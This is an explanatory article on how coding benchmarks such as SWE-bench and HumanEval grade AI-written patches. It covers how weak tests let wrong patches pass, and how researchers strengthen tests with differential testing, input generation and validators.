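# Strengthening the tests that grade AI-written code

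## How a coding benchmark judges a patch and how a wrong patch passes

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well an AI system writes software. The system submits a program or a patch (a proposed change to an existing code base), and a script runs tests on it. If every test passes, the task counts as solved. This kind of grading takes little work, is repeatable, and needs no human judge, and most of the recent claims of progress in automated bug fixing rely on it. But the tests cover only a few of a very large number of possible cases, so a patch that fails only in untested cases gets the same mark as a correct one. Strengthening a benchmark's tests means adding or repairing tests until wrong patches fail and correct patches still pass.

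### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the research on weak tests uses SWE-bench or one of its descendants. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) assembled 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task began as a pull request, a set of changes that a developer submits for a project's maintainers to review. They started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue (usually a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's test files. The edits to test files supply the grading tests, and the remaining edits form the reference patch, the developers' own fix, which many papers call the gold patch.

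The solver, a language model or an agent that runs on one, receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the repository has 438,000 lines of code. The pull request's tests are hidden tests, which the solver cannot read or run while it works. It can read and run the older tests that came with the repository, called visible tests.

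Once the solver returns a patch, the grading script restores the repository to its state before the reference patch, adds the pull request's test files, applies the solver's patch and runs those files. The result depends on two lists of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and pass with the reference patch, so they check that the issue is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the reference patch, so they check that the solver's patch has not broken anything that used to work. The task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test that is missing from the output counts as a failure.

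The list of fail-to-pass tests is often very short. The median task has one, alongside 51 pass-to-pass tests. The script runs only the test files that the pull request touched, so it may skip the tests that would detect damage to a distant part of the code base.

Later studies mostly use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems and removed those with over-specific tests, vague descriptions or tests that failed because of setup problems. All of these defects make correct patches fail. Despite the name "Verified", the screening did not target tests that let wrong patches through.

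Older benchmarks posed smaller problems. HumanEval, the best known, consists mostly of self-contained functions that take a few lines to write. Its tests call each function with some arguments and compare the result with a stored answer. In a programming contest, the problem statement specifies the input format, the range of every number in the input, and the output required. Anyone with one correct solution can generate thousands of new inputs and run the solution on them to get the right answers. A program called an input validator rejects any input that the statement doesn't allow.

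A repository offers much less to work with. The issue is often a user's complaint about one symptom. What the code does may depend on settings, stored data or functions many files away, and several different patches may resolve the same issue. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed from the developers' code. Some of those 45 changed a different place in the code.

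### Tests that confirm one fix

A developer who writes a test for a pull request has one patch in mind. The test should fail on the old code, which shows that the bug was real, and pass on the new code. It then stays in the project to catch the bug if a later change brings it back. Reviewers also read the code, so the test doesn't have to show on its own that the fix is right. A benchmark runs the test without that review, on patches the test's author never saw, from solvers that may have misread the issue in ways the author had no reason to expect.

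SWE-bench validates its tests against only two programs, the code before the fix and the code after it. A test that distinguishes those two may not distinguish a wrong patch from the correct fix. Wu and colleagues point out that a fail-to-pass test may capture only one example of what the issue requires. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes passing the developers' tests as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and its strengthened tests reject about a fifth of the patches from leading agents that the original tests had accepted.

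A correct patch can also fail the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and reports that some tests check too little of the requested feature while others require details nobody asked for. It says the overly strict tests arose because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. A fairer way to evaluate a test suite would be to run it on many correct and incorrect patches for the same issue. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this for AI-written tests, with a pool of each kind of patch for every task.

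Researchers on automated program repair, who were generating patches well before language models did, call a patch "plausible" if it passes the given tests, whether or not it is correct. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) points out that a plausible patch can still fail a test outside the given set, so someone has to inspect it before calling it correct. Researchers initially reported how many plausible patches their repair systems had found. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) recounts a later re-examination of three of these early systems, which showed that the overwhelming majority of their plausible patches were wrong.

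### A refund function and four patches

A small invented function makes it easier to see how this happens. Suppose a shop's code base needs a function `refund(amount, days)`, where `days` is the number of days since the purchase. A customer should get the full amount back through day 30, half of it through day 60 and nothing later, and the function must record each refund in a ledger. The reference patch looks like this:

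```python
def refund(amount, days):
    if days <= 30:
        paid = amount
    elif days <= 60:
        paid = amount / 2
    else:
        paid = 0
    if paid > 0:
        ledger.append((days, paid))
    return paid
```

The pull request contains one test, which checks that `refund(100, 10)` returns 100. Four solvers submit patches.

- Patch A has `days < 30` where the reference patch has `days <= 30`, so a customer who returns something on day 30 gets only half.
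- Patch B pays the right amounts and never writes to the ledger.
- Patch C sets `paid` to `amount / 2` in the last branch as well, so the shop goes on paying half after day 60.
- Patch D does everything the shop wants, but it stores each ledger entry as a record with named fields, where the reference patch stores a pair of numbers.

All four patches pass, and only D deserves to.

The reason lies in how a test is built. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a test into the input, the program, the output and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. In the refund test, the input is the pair (100, 10). The program returns a value and, if it works correctly, adds a line to the ledger. The oracle is an assertion, a line of the test that checks what the program did against what it should have done. Here it compares the return value with 100.

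*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines "input" broadly, as anything that can change the program's observable behaviour, including configuration settings and the contents of a database. It defines what a test may observe just as broadly, so checking the ledger in the refund test would have been as legitimate as checking the return value.

### The chain from a fault to a failed test

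A fault in the code does not make a test fail by itself. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, set out the steps in between, which testing researchers call the RIPR model, for reachability, infection, propagation and revealability:

1. The test reaches the faulty code, meaning that it runs it.
2. Running that code puts the program into a wrong state: some variable or stored value is not what it should be.
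3. The wrong value spreads to an output, or to anything else that the test could observe.
4. An assertion looks at that output and finds the discrepancy.

If any step fails, the test passes and the fault stays hidden. With `days` equal to 10, patch C fails at the first step because the program never enters the branch for late returns. With patch A, the test does run the faulty comparison, but 10 is both below 30 and at most 30, so the faulty and correct versions take the same branch and no value goes wrong. Patch B fails only at the last step. It leaves the ledger empty when there should be one entry, and the test could have read the ledger, but its only assertion checks the return value.

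Each of these breaks corresponds to a gap in the tests. Patch C passes because the tests never run one branch, patch A because they lack a needed input, and patch B because they lack a needed assertion.

In the remaining case, a value goes wrong but the error disappears before it reaches an output. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, using a function that computes the elements two sets have in common. They change a helper so that it reports every set as empty, which makes the function return an empty result. The test still passes because it uses two sets with nothing in common, for which an empty result is correct. Two overlapping sets would have exposed the change, so this is also a missing input, although a test that called the helper directly would have caught it too.

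A new input fixes both an unrun branch and a missing input, but the two are found in different ways. A coverage tool records which lines and branches the tests execute, so after the original refund test it would flag the branch for late returns. With tests for days 45 and 90 added, every branch outcome has run at least once, and branch coverage (the share of a program's decision outcomes that the tests execute) is 100 per cent. Patch A still passes all the tests, and the tool does not flag the missing input that would expose it.

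Coverage can also mislead if it is measured on the wrong program. A variant of patch C might leave out the last branch and pay half for everything after day 30. Tests at days 10 and 45 would run all of the variant's code, and only measuring coverage on the reference patch would show that they never run the last branch.

These gaps occur in real tasks. One SWE-bench task is to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The password has to be a string at that point, so the reference patch converts it. The original test uses only a password that is already a string, and Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that pass without the conversion. Like patch A, they pass because the test leaves out the input that would expose the error, which here is a type of value rather than a boundary.

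*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes another Django task, closer to patch C. The task is to change how `escape()` formats text. A second function, `urlize()`, takes that text and has to undo the formatting before it processes web addresses, so the reference patch changes both. An agent's patch changed only `escape()` and passed because no test ran the path through `urlize()`.

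Li and colleagues sort the weaknesses they found in SWE-bench Verified into four patterns: too little exploration of inputs, paths through the patch that no test runs, weak assertions, and missing environmental context. The first three are the gaps described above. The fourth also fits if "input" has the broad sense that Barr and colleagues give it, because the environment is part of what a test feeds to the program.

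### Where the chain tends to break

Researchers plant faults to find out which step fails most often. A mutant is a deliberately altered version of a correct program or patch. If the tests fail on it, they have "killed" it, and if it passes every test, it is a surviving mutant. A surviving mutant that behaves wrongly reveals a gap in the tests. Patch A is one such mutant, made by changing `<=` to `<` in the reference patch.

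Du and colleagues ran more than 40,000 mutants of ten open-source projects through over a million test runs and compared each program's state with that of the unaltered version. When a test ran the altered code, the state went wrong in 64.3 to 94.1 per cent of cases. The wrong state then reached the test code in 84.9 to 92.6 per cent of cases. The noticeable drop came at the last step, from a wrong value reaching the test code to the test failing. The researchers estimate that checking values that had already gone wrong could kill 18.5 to 89.4 per cent of the surviving mutants. That range is too wide to support a typical figure, but even its lower end means that many tests miss a fault only because they don't check a value it has made wrong.

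Vera-Pérez and colleagues made cruder mutants by deleting the whole body of a function. In 15 Java projects, they examined 312 deletions that the tests had failed to detect. In 63 per cent of them, the existing tests put the program into a wrong state but either could not observe the error or did not check for it. The study covers only functions that some test already ran, so it cannot show how common unrun branches are. A capable agent's mistakes also tend to resemble patch A more than an empty function, and for those mistakes I expect missing inputs to matter more than these figures suggest.

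### Catching A, B and C without losing D

One added test is enough to catch each wrong patch. The table shows the test results for the patches. Each ledger test starts from an empty ledger.

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `refund(100, 10)` returns 100 (the original) | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| `refund(100, 30)` returns 100 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| after `refund(100, 10)`, the ledger holds one entry | pass | fail | pass | pass |
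| `refund(100, 90)` returns 0 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| after `refund(100, 10)`, the ledger's entry equals `(10, 100)` | pass | fail | pass | fail |

The last row shows how strengthening a test can go wrong. Comparing the entry with the exact pair catches patch B, but it also fails patch D only because D uses a format that the issue never prescribed. Counting entries avoids this problem but accepts a patch that records the wrong amount.

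A false acceptance occurs when a wrong patch passes, as A, B and C do under the original test. A false rejection occurs when a correct patch fails, as D does in the last row. Most papers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but which is which varies between papers. Yu and colleagues treat a pass as the positive result, so their false positive is a wrong patch that the tests accept. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025), which is written for engineers who respond to alarms, treats a failing test as the positive result, so its false positive is a test that fails on correct code. A low false-positive rate can therefore mean that few wrong patches pass in one paper and that few correct patches fail in another.

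Barr and colleagues put the same pair of errors into logic. Let *G* be an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and *O* the oracle a tester actually has. *O* is sound if it accepts only behaviour that *G* accepts, and complete if it accepts everything that *G* accepts:

- soundness: *O*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)
- completeness: *G*(*a*) ⇒ *O*(*a*)

Here *a* stands for a run of the program together with what the tester observes. An unsound oracle leads to false acceptances and an incomplete one to false rejections, and in general no oracle can be both sound and complete. Even a perfect oracle judges only the runs that take place, so it would accept Patch A's payment on day 10, which is correct. There are too many possible runs to test them all. Johnson-Matthews (2024), in *Introduction to Software Testing*, calculates that a function of just three ordinary integers has roughly 80 octillion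 possible inputs.

### The test oracle problem

Computers can generate millions of test inputs, but it is harder to know what the program should do with each one. Barr and colleagues call this the test oracle problem. They sort the ways to decide whether a program behaved correctly into four groups. A formal specification may state the right behaviour. A tester may derive it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Some failures, such as crashes, are wrong in almost any program. If none of these methods is enough, a person has to judge. Only 56 of the 694 publications they collected deal with this last case, although they say that testers in industry usually check outputs by hand.

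The reference patch is the closest thing a benchmark has to an automatic oracle. Differential testing uses it by running two programs on the same input and examining any difference in behaviour. With an amount of 100 and every day from 0 to 90, patch A and the reference patch return different payments only on day 30, so the comparison quickly finds a boundary that nobody thought to test. Patch D produces a different ledger entry from the reference patch on every day through day 60, but all of those differences are harmless. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a difference as strong evidence only if the program has to handle that input and the expected behaviour follows from the requirement. Any other difference is left for someone to investigate.

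Sometimes the requirement does not determine the correct behavior. The reference patch pays no refund after day 60, so it writes nothing to the ledger. Another solver might record a refund of zero, reasoning that the shop will want a trace of the request. The issue calls for a record of "each refund" but does not specify whether a payment of zero counts as one. Harman and colleagues observe that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. A test that required either behavior would enforce a decision that the shop has not yet made.

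## How often wrong patches pass existing tests

Measured rates of false acceptance range from about 8 per cent of passing patches to 95 per cent. The rates differ mostly because the studies examined different patches, used different people or tools to judge them, and divided by different totals.

### Early repair tools

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches of three early repair systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. GenProg's developers had reported repairing 55 of 105 bugs in open-source programs such as the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff.

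Most of the reported patches were not even plausible. Of 414 GenProg patches, 304 gave wrong output on the tests that were supposed to check them. The scripts had accepted them because they checked only the program's exit code, which is normally zero when a program ends without an error, and not its output. That left 110 plausible patches, of which 5 were correct. For RSRepair, 4 of 44 plausible patches were correct, and for AE, 3 of 27. Qi and colleagues backed these verdicts with test cases that made the wrong patches fail.

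Of the 110 plausible GenProg patches, 104 amounted to deleting something. Typically one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, and a patch that removed the feature made the test pass. Some patches for libtiff removed a faulty overflow check and so reopened a known security hole. To see how often deletion alone could produce plausible patches, the researchers built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs, compared with GenProg's 18.

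These systems tried many small edits and could run the tests as they searched, so they could easily happen on gaps in what the tests checked. Their 95 per cent error rate is a poor guide to the rate for agents that read an issue and never see the grading tests.

### A manual count on SWE-bench

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports an early count of wrong patches from a language-model agent that passed the existing tests. The count covers 251 patches that SWE-agent, running on GPT-4, produced for the full SWE-bench and that passed every grading test. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the reference patch, and the whole team discussed disagreements.

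The study classed 78 patches, or 31 per cent, as passing because of weak tests. Of these, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the reference patch. The study counted another 82 patches separately because the issue or its comments already contained the solution. These leaks cast doubt on the solver's skill, but better tests would not fix them because a patch copied from the issue may be correct.

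The paper's headline figures cover both leaked solutions and weak tests, which together produced 160 "suspicious" patches and lowered the score from 12.47 to 3.97 per cent. The 78 patches that passed because of weak tests amount to only 3.4 points. But each patch was put in only one group, so nobody knows how many of the 82 patches with leaked solutions were also wrong. If those 82 are excluded, 78 of the remaining 169 patches, or 46 per cent, passed because of weak tests.

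The judging was also less strict than in the work of Qi and colleagues, because it relied on reading code and didn't include a failing test for each wrong patch. The group of 9 is doubtful, since a correct patch may change different code from the reference patch. One of the published examples of an incorrect patch is also doubtful. The task was to make Django's `OrderedSet`, which stores its elements in a dictionary, iterable in reverse. According to Aleithan and colleagues, the reference patch reverses the whole dictionary and the AI's patch reverses only the keys, so the outputs differ. But Python reverses a dictionary by going through its keys backwards, so the two patches as described should give the same sequence, and running both on a small set would have shown whether they do.

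The same team reviewed SWE-agent's passing patches on two subsets of the benchmark. They judged 25 of 112 incorrect or incomplete on SWE-bench Verified, and 8 of 54 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version that costs less to run.

### Comparing patches by what they do

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) relied more on running code. They collected 877 plausible patches for SWE-bench Verified from the agent systems CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands.

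They started by running all the developers' test files, including those that SWE-bench's grading script skips. They disregarded tests of coding conventions, such as a ban on trailing spaces, and repeated suspicious tests 20 times on the reference patch to exclude any that failed at random. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8 per cent) failed these tests, which the developers had already written. One of the failing patches changed how Django encodes session data in an older format. A test in a file that the pull request had not touched showed that the new encoding did not work with Django's existing decoder.

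To find errors that the developers' tests could not reveal, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which applies differential testing to an AI's patch and the reference patch. It works in three steps:

1. It looks for functions that either patch changes, or that lead to changed code, and that the developers' tests call directly. It keeps up to ten, preferring those closest to the change.
2. For each function, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other.
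3. It runs each test 20 times on both versions. A test counts only if it passes every time on one version and fails at least once on the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6 per cent. Of these, 45 also failed the developers' tests, and the other 215 passed every test in the repository. Another 23 patches failed a developer's test, but PatchDiff found no difference in their behaviour. Neither method flagged the remaining 594.

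To find out which differences were errors, one researcher examined a sample of 77 of the 260 patches and consulted a second on ambiguous cases. They judged 22 patches incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

One clearly incorrect patch was for SymPy, an algebra library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating an ordinary point in the plane. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The AI's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would now accept a point with imaginary coordinates. Half of the 22 incorrect patches similarly resolved the issue but broke something that used to work. Another six fixed only part of the problem.

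One of the undecided cases concerns Matplotlib, a plotting library that could not save certain figures because each had an attached canvas object that Python cannot store. With the AI's patch, the figure loads without a canvas, while with the reference patch, the canvas is available again after loading. The only request in the issue is for saving to work, and Wang and colleagues found nothing in the repository that shows which behavior is correct.

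### From 77 patches to a headline estimate

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11 per cent of the plausible patches are wrong. The calculation goes as follows:

- In the sample, 22 of 77 patches were incorrect, which is 28.6 per cent. Applied to all 260 patches with a difference, that gives about 74.
- Adding the 23 patches that only the developers' tests caught gives about 97.
- Dividing 97 by 877 gives 11 per cent.

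The three systems each attempted the same 500 tasks once, for 1,500 attempts in total. Removing 97 successes therefore lowers the average score by about 6.5 percentage points, though the paper reports 6.2 points in the abstract and 6.4 in the main text.

This estimate counts all 51 undecided patches as not wrong. It would rise to 21 per cent if half of them were wrong, and to 31 per cent if all were. The sample cannot show how many are wrong. Some may be impossible to settle because the issue leaves the choice open, as with the ledger entry for a refund of zero.

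Sampling error matters less. The researchers put the margin of error for a sample of this size at 9.4 percentage points, which would put the estimate between roughly 8 and 14 per cent. The calculation also counts the 594 unflagged patches as correct, although nobody inspected them and PatchDiff wrote its tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model even then. Any wrong patches among the undecided or unflagged ones would raise the figure, so 11 per cent is more likely to be too low than too high.

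The undecided cases are a bigger obstacle to adding tests. Of the 77 sampled patches, the developers' tests had already caught 11. Among the other 66, where only a new test could change the result, 11 were incorrect, 4 were correct and 51 were undecided. Even with the issue, the reference patch and a failing test to examine, the researchers could decide fewer than a quarter of these cases. A benchmark that adopted all of PatchDiff's tests would reject all 260 patches, and many of the rejections would have no basis in the issue.

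Excluding the 260 patches would also shrink Learn-by-interact's lead over OpenHands from 7.2 points (60.2 per cent against 53.0) to 2.2. Most of the patches behind that change have not been shown to be either correct or incorrect.

### What project maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers can better judge what the project needs. In an experiment published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, as they would any contribution, and were not told whether a person or an AI had written them.

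They also reviewed 47 of the developers' own reference patches and accepted only 68 per cent, although the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers differ, and a project's standards change over the years. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34 per cent of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. The test score needs no such adjustment because every reference patch passes the tests.

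After adjusting for how often maintainers rejected human patches, their acceptance rate for AI-written patches was on average 24 percentage points below the automated test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches. The true baseline could plausibly lie anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent, and the published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

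The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. Even when the researchers counted every patch rated above 80 per cent as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so the maintainers were not just rejecting patches that were almost ready.

But the 24 points do not measure false acceptance, because the maintainers rejected patches for different reasons:

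- **Broken function.** The patch doesn't resolve the issue, has bugs, or damages other code. A better test could have caught many of these.
- **Code quality.** The patch works but is long-winded or ignores the project's conventions. A test that checks behaviour will normally pass it, and should.

The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more passing patches with functional faults than its predecessor. Claude 4 Opus's acceptance rate hardly rose, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only on quality. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Anthropic models. Better tests would therefore close only part of the gap, and how much they close would vary by model.

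An agent whose patch was rejected might still have been able to do the job, because it had only one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The reviewers also could not run the project's automated checks on these old versions of the code.

### Review requirements that a test can check

A reviewer may insist that an old interface keep working or that an error message name the value that caused the error. Such requirements fall between basic function and style, and a test can check both of these. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls them review constraints and presents a benchmark built around them, with 303 tasks in 75 Python repositories.

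He and colleagues began with real review comments on merged pull requests. A language model extracted the individual requests, and filters removed those about naming, formatting or documentation. An AI agent then planted a bug in a suitable place in another repository and wrote an issue, functional tests for the bug, and constraint tests for the reviewer's requirement. It also wrote two fixes, one that passes only the functional tests and one that passes both sets. The researchers kept a task only if all the tests gave the expected results, and then inspected it by hand.

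In one task, a data library accepts a number type, `complex128`, that it cannot export to the file format of the statistics program Stata. The functional test checks that the library now raises an error. The constraint requires the error message to name the unsupported type, so the constraint test looks for `complex128` in the message. Half of all the tasks have a constraint on how the program reports errors.

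He and colleagues gave the tasks to four models and told them the constraint in plain language. Of the 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34 per cent) failed the constraint tests. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, failed on 67 of its 227 passing patches. The three stronger models had some of their worst results where the constraint required a fix to cover more than the case in the issue. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, met only 46 per cent of those constraints when its patch passed the functional tests.

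When the researchers left the constraint out of the instructions, about 49 per cent of the passing patches violated it (roughly 346 of 706). This figure is harder to interpret. An experienced developer might infer some constraints from the surrounding code, but the solver had no way of knowing others, and failing a patch for violating those would repeat the mistake of failing patch D for its ledger format. The 34 per cent figure doesn't have this problem, because the models in that case knew what the reviewer wanted.

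For SWE-Gate, He and colleagues kept only tasks where a patch could pass the functional tests and still violate the task's constraint. The benchmark therefore can't be used to estimate how often passing patches in other benchmarks violate such constraints.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Measurement | Passing patches | Judge | Wrong or rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, GenProg | 110 | analysis and new failing tests | 95% |
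| Aleithan and colleagues, weak tests only | 251 | researchers comparing code | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues, all developer tests | 877 | existing tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, estimate | 877 | existing tests and a manual sample | about 11% |
| Maintainers' reviews | 265 | four maintainers | about half, after adjustment |
| He and colleagues, constraint stated | 644 | constraint tests | 34% |

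An average of the last column would not describe any benchmark, because the patches were judged by different standards: whether a patch breaks an existing test, whether it matches the developers' fix, whether it meets an extra requirement, or whether a maintainer would merge it. For example, a long-winded patch that works perfectly would break no existing tests, but a maintainer might refuse to merge it.

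The percentage of passing patches that are wrong also depends on the solver, even when the tests stay the same. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct patch and one wrong patch in five. A weak solver submits 100 patches, of which 10 are correct. The tests accept those 10 and 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so 64 per cent of the passing patches are wrong. A stronger solver submits 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. The tests accept those 60 and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so only 12 per cent of the passing patches are wrong. Part of the gap between GenProg's 95 per cent and the 11 per cent for later agents may exist because the later agents write more correct patches.

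The inflation in a benchmark score equals the share of passing patches that are wrong multiplied by the share of tasks that the solver passed. SWE-agent passed 10.9 per cent of the full SWE-bench, and 31 per cent of its passing patches were wrong, which inflated its score by 3.4 points. For the three systems in the PatchDiff study, only 11 per cent of passing patches were wrong, but the systems passed 58.5 per cent of their tasks on average, so the inflation was nearly twice as large.

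The 77 patches that Wang and colleagues inspected all came from the group that already looked suspicious, and OpenAI concentrated its audit of SWE-bench Verified on 138 tasks that models had solved inconsistently. Checking where faults are expected helps researchers find them but is a poor way to estimate how common they are. Wu and colleagues coded 33 studies and audits of patch correctness and declined to pool their rates for reasons like this. They add that many of the studies share the same benchmarks, so one badly tested task can turn up in several of them and look like independent confirmation.

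Comparing results within a single set of patches avoids most of these difficulties. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, they changed only the number of test files and kept the same patches, tasks and reference solutions. The extra files therefore caused the 4.5-point drop in the average score.

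## Searching for inputs that break wrong programs

For self-contained functions and contest problems, one correct solution can supply the expected outputs. Strengthening the tests then means finding legal inputs for which a wrong program's output differs from that of the reference solution.

### EvalPlus

One HumanEval task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the common elements and then converted them to a set, a Python type with no fixed order. Small numbers often come out of a set in ascending order anyway, and they did for all of HumanEval's own inputs, so the program passed. With `[6, 8, 1]` as both lists, it returns `[8, 1, 6]`.

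Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, exposed this error with EvalPlus, a tool that generates test inputs automatically. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the reference solution and a few existing test inputs, and proposes new inputs that might expose mistakes. Three different prompts produce about 30 of these "seed" inputs per task.
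2. The tool picks an input at random and changes it in a way that suits its data type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1, cuts or repeats part of a string, or removes, repeats, inserts or alters an item in a list. Each new input joins the pool, where the tool may pick it and change it again. One hour of this yields up to 1,000 more inputs per task.
3. A contract keeps illegal inputs out of the pool. It is a condition that every input must meet, written as an assertion such as `assert n > 0`. The researchers wrote contracts by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks.
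4. The tool runs the program under test and the reference solution on every input, and fails the program if their outputs differ.

The refund function from earlier shows why EvalPlus uses both a model and mutation. Patch A fails only on day 30. Each mutation step moves the date by one day, so reaching day 30 from a seed input with day 10 would take at least 20 steps. A model that reads `days <= 30` in the reference solution can propose day 30 at once. A model is also better at producing inputs with a special structure, such as palindromes, because a random change would usually destroy that structure. But querying a model thousands of times is slow and expensive, whereas mutation costs almost nothing.

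The last step depends entirely on the reference solution being correct. When Liu and colleagues rewrote HumanEval's reference solutions and compared the new versions with the old, they found defects in 18 of the originals. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the 18, a function that checks whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because of missing brackets. If EvalPlus had used that function as its reference, it would have failed every correct program tested on that date.

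### How scores fell on HumanEval+

The strengthened benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per task, compared with 9.6 in the original. A reduced version with 16 tests per task gives almost the same results. Nearly all the scores of the 26 models fell. With one attempt per task, GPT-4 dropped from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent and ChatGPT from 73.2 to 63.4. The ranking also changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, had done no better than ChatGPT on the old tests but beat it on the new ones.

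The scores fell further when models had many attempts, and the formula for the usual measure, pass@*k*, helps explain why. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* programs passes. If a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them pass, then, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) sets out, the estimate for that task is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

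where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Liu and colleagues sampled 200 programs per task. Suppose that all 200 are wrong and the tests let two of them through. Pass@1 is then 1 per cent, which does little harm. But pass@100 is 75 per cent, because a random half of the programs will probably include at least one of those two. In the actual results, the largest relative fall was 19.3 per cent for a single sampled program and 28.9 per cent for 100.

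These scores are now out of date. GPT-4 failed only 39 of the 164 tasks in 2023, and models have improved so much since then that HumanEval+ can probably barely distinguish the leading ones. It still has other uses. *Compound Prompt Constraints*, from September 2026, for example, uses it to measure how a prompt's format, persona and urgency affect the code that models write.

### Illegal inputs in contest problems

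Contest problems are harder than HumanEval's and have stricter input rules. Platforms such as Codeforces generally keep their full tests private, so researchers who turn contest problems into datasets have to make their own. The tests made for CodeContests, the dataset behind the AlphaCode model, came largely from mutating existing ones.

Mutation works badly when the rules for inputs are complicated. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) checked 1.18 million of the generated CodeContests tests and found that only 67.1 per cent had legal inputs. For more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected at least nine in ten correct submissions, because some inputs were illegal and because CodeContests accepted only one answer even though many problems have several.

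A small example shows how an illegal input can condemn a correct program. The problem is to put numbered jobs in an order that obeys a list of rules such as "job 1 before job 2", and the statement promises that the rules never form a loop. There are two standard ways to solve it:

- Program P prints any job that has no unfinished job ahead of it, crosses it off, and repeats until it can find no such job.
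- Program Q starts from job 1 and follows the rules forward as far as they lead. It notes when it finishes with each job and prints the jobs in the reverse of that order.

| Rules in the input | P prints | Q prints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 before 2, 2 before 3 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 1 before 2, 2 before 3, 3 before 2 | 1 | 1 2 3 |

The second input breaks the promise, since job 2 would have to come both before and after job 3. P gets stuck after job 1 and prints only "1", while Q prints an order that violates the last rule. Whichever program is the reference solution sets the expected output, so the other one fails. Yet both programs are correct, because neither had to handle a loop.

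### Generator, validator and checker

CodeContests+ replaces the old tests for each problem with the work of three programs, all written by AI agents.

An agent writes the generator, a program that produces inputs, after reading the problem statement, listing the constraints and considering what mistakes contestants might make. The generator takes options such as the input's size and pattern, and the agent supplies about 20 commands that run it with different options. Changing the random seed gives more inputs of the same kind. The generator can also produce inputs too large for a model to write out directly, such as a graph with a million vertices.

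If an input breaks a constraint, the validator reports which constraint and, where possible, which line, and the agent uses the report to revise the generator. The validator can be wrong too, so it has to accept the sample inputs in the problem statement. That check catches a validator that crashes or is too strict, but not one that omits a constraint.

The checker decides whether an output is correct. About a quarter of Codeforces problems accept more than one answer. In the job problem, with *n* jobs and few rules, there may be far too many valid orders to store, so the checker reads the rules and tests whether the submitted order obeys them.

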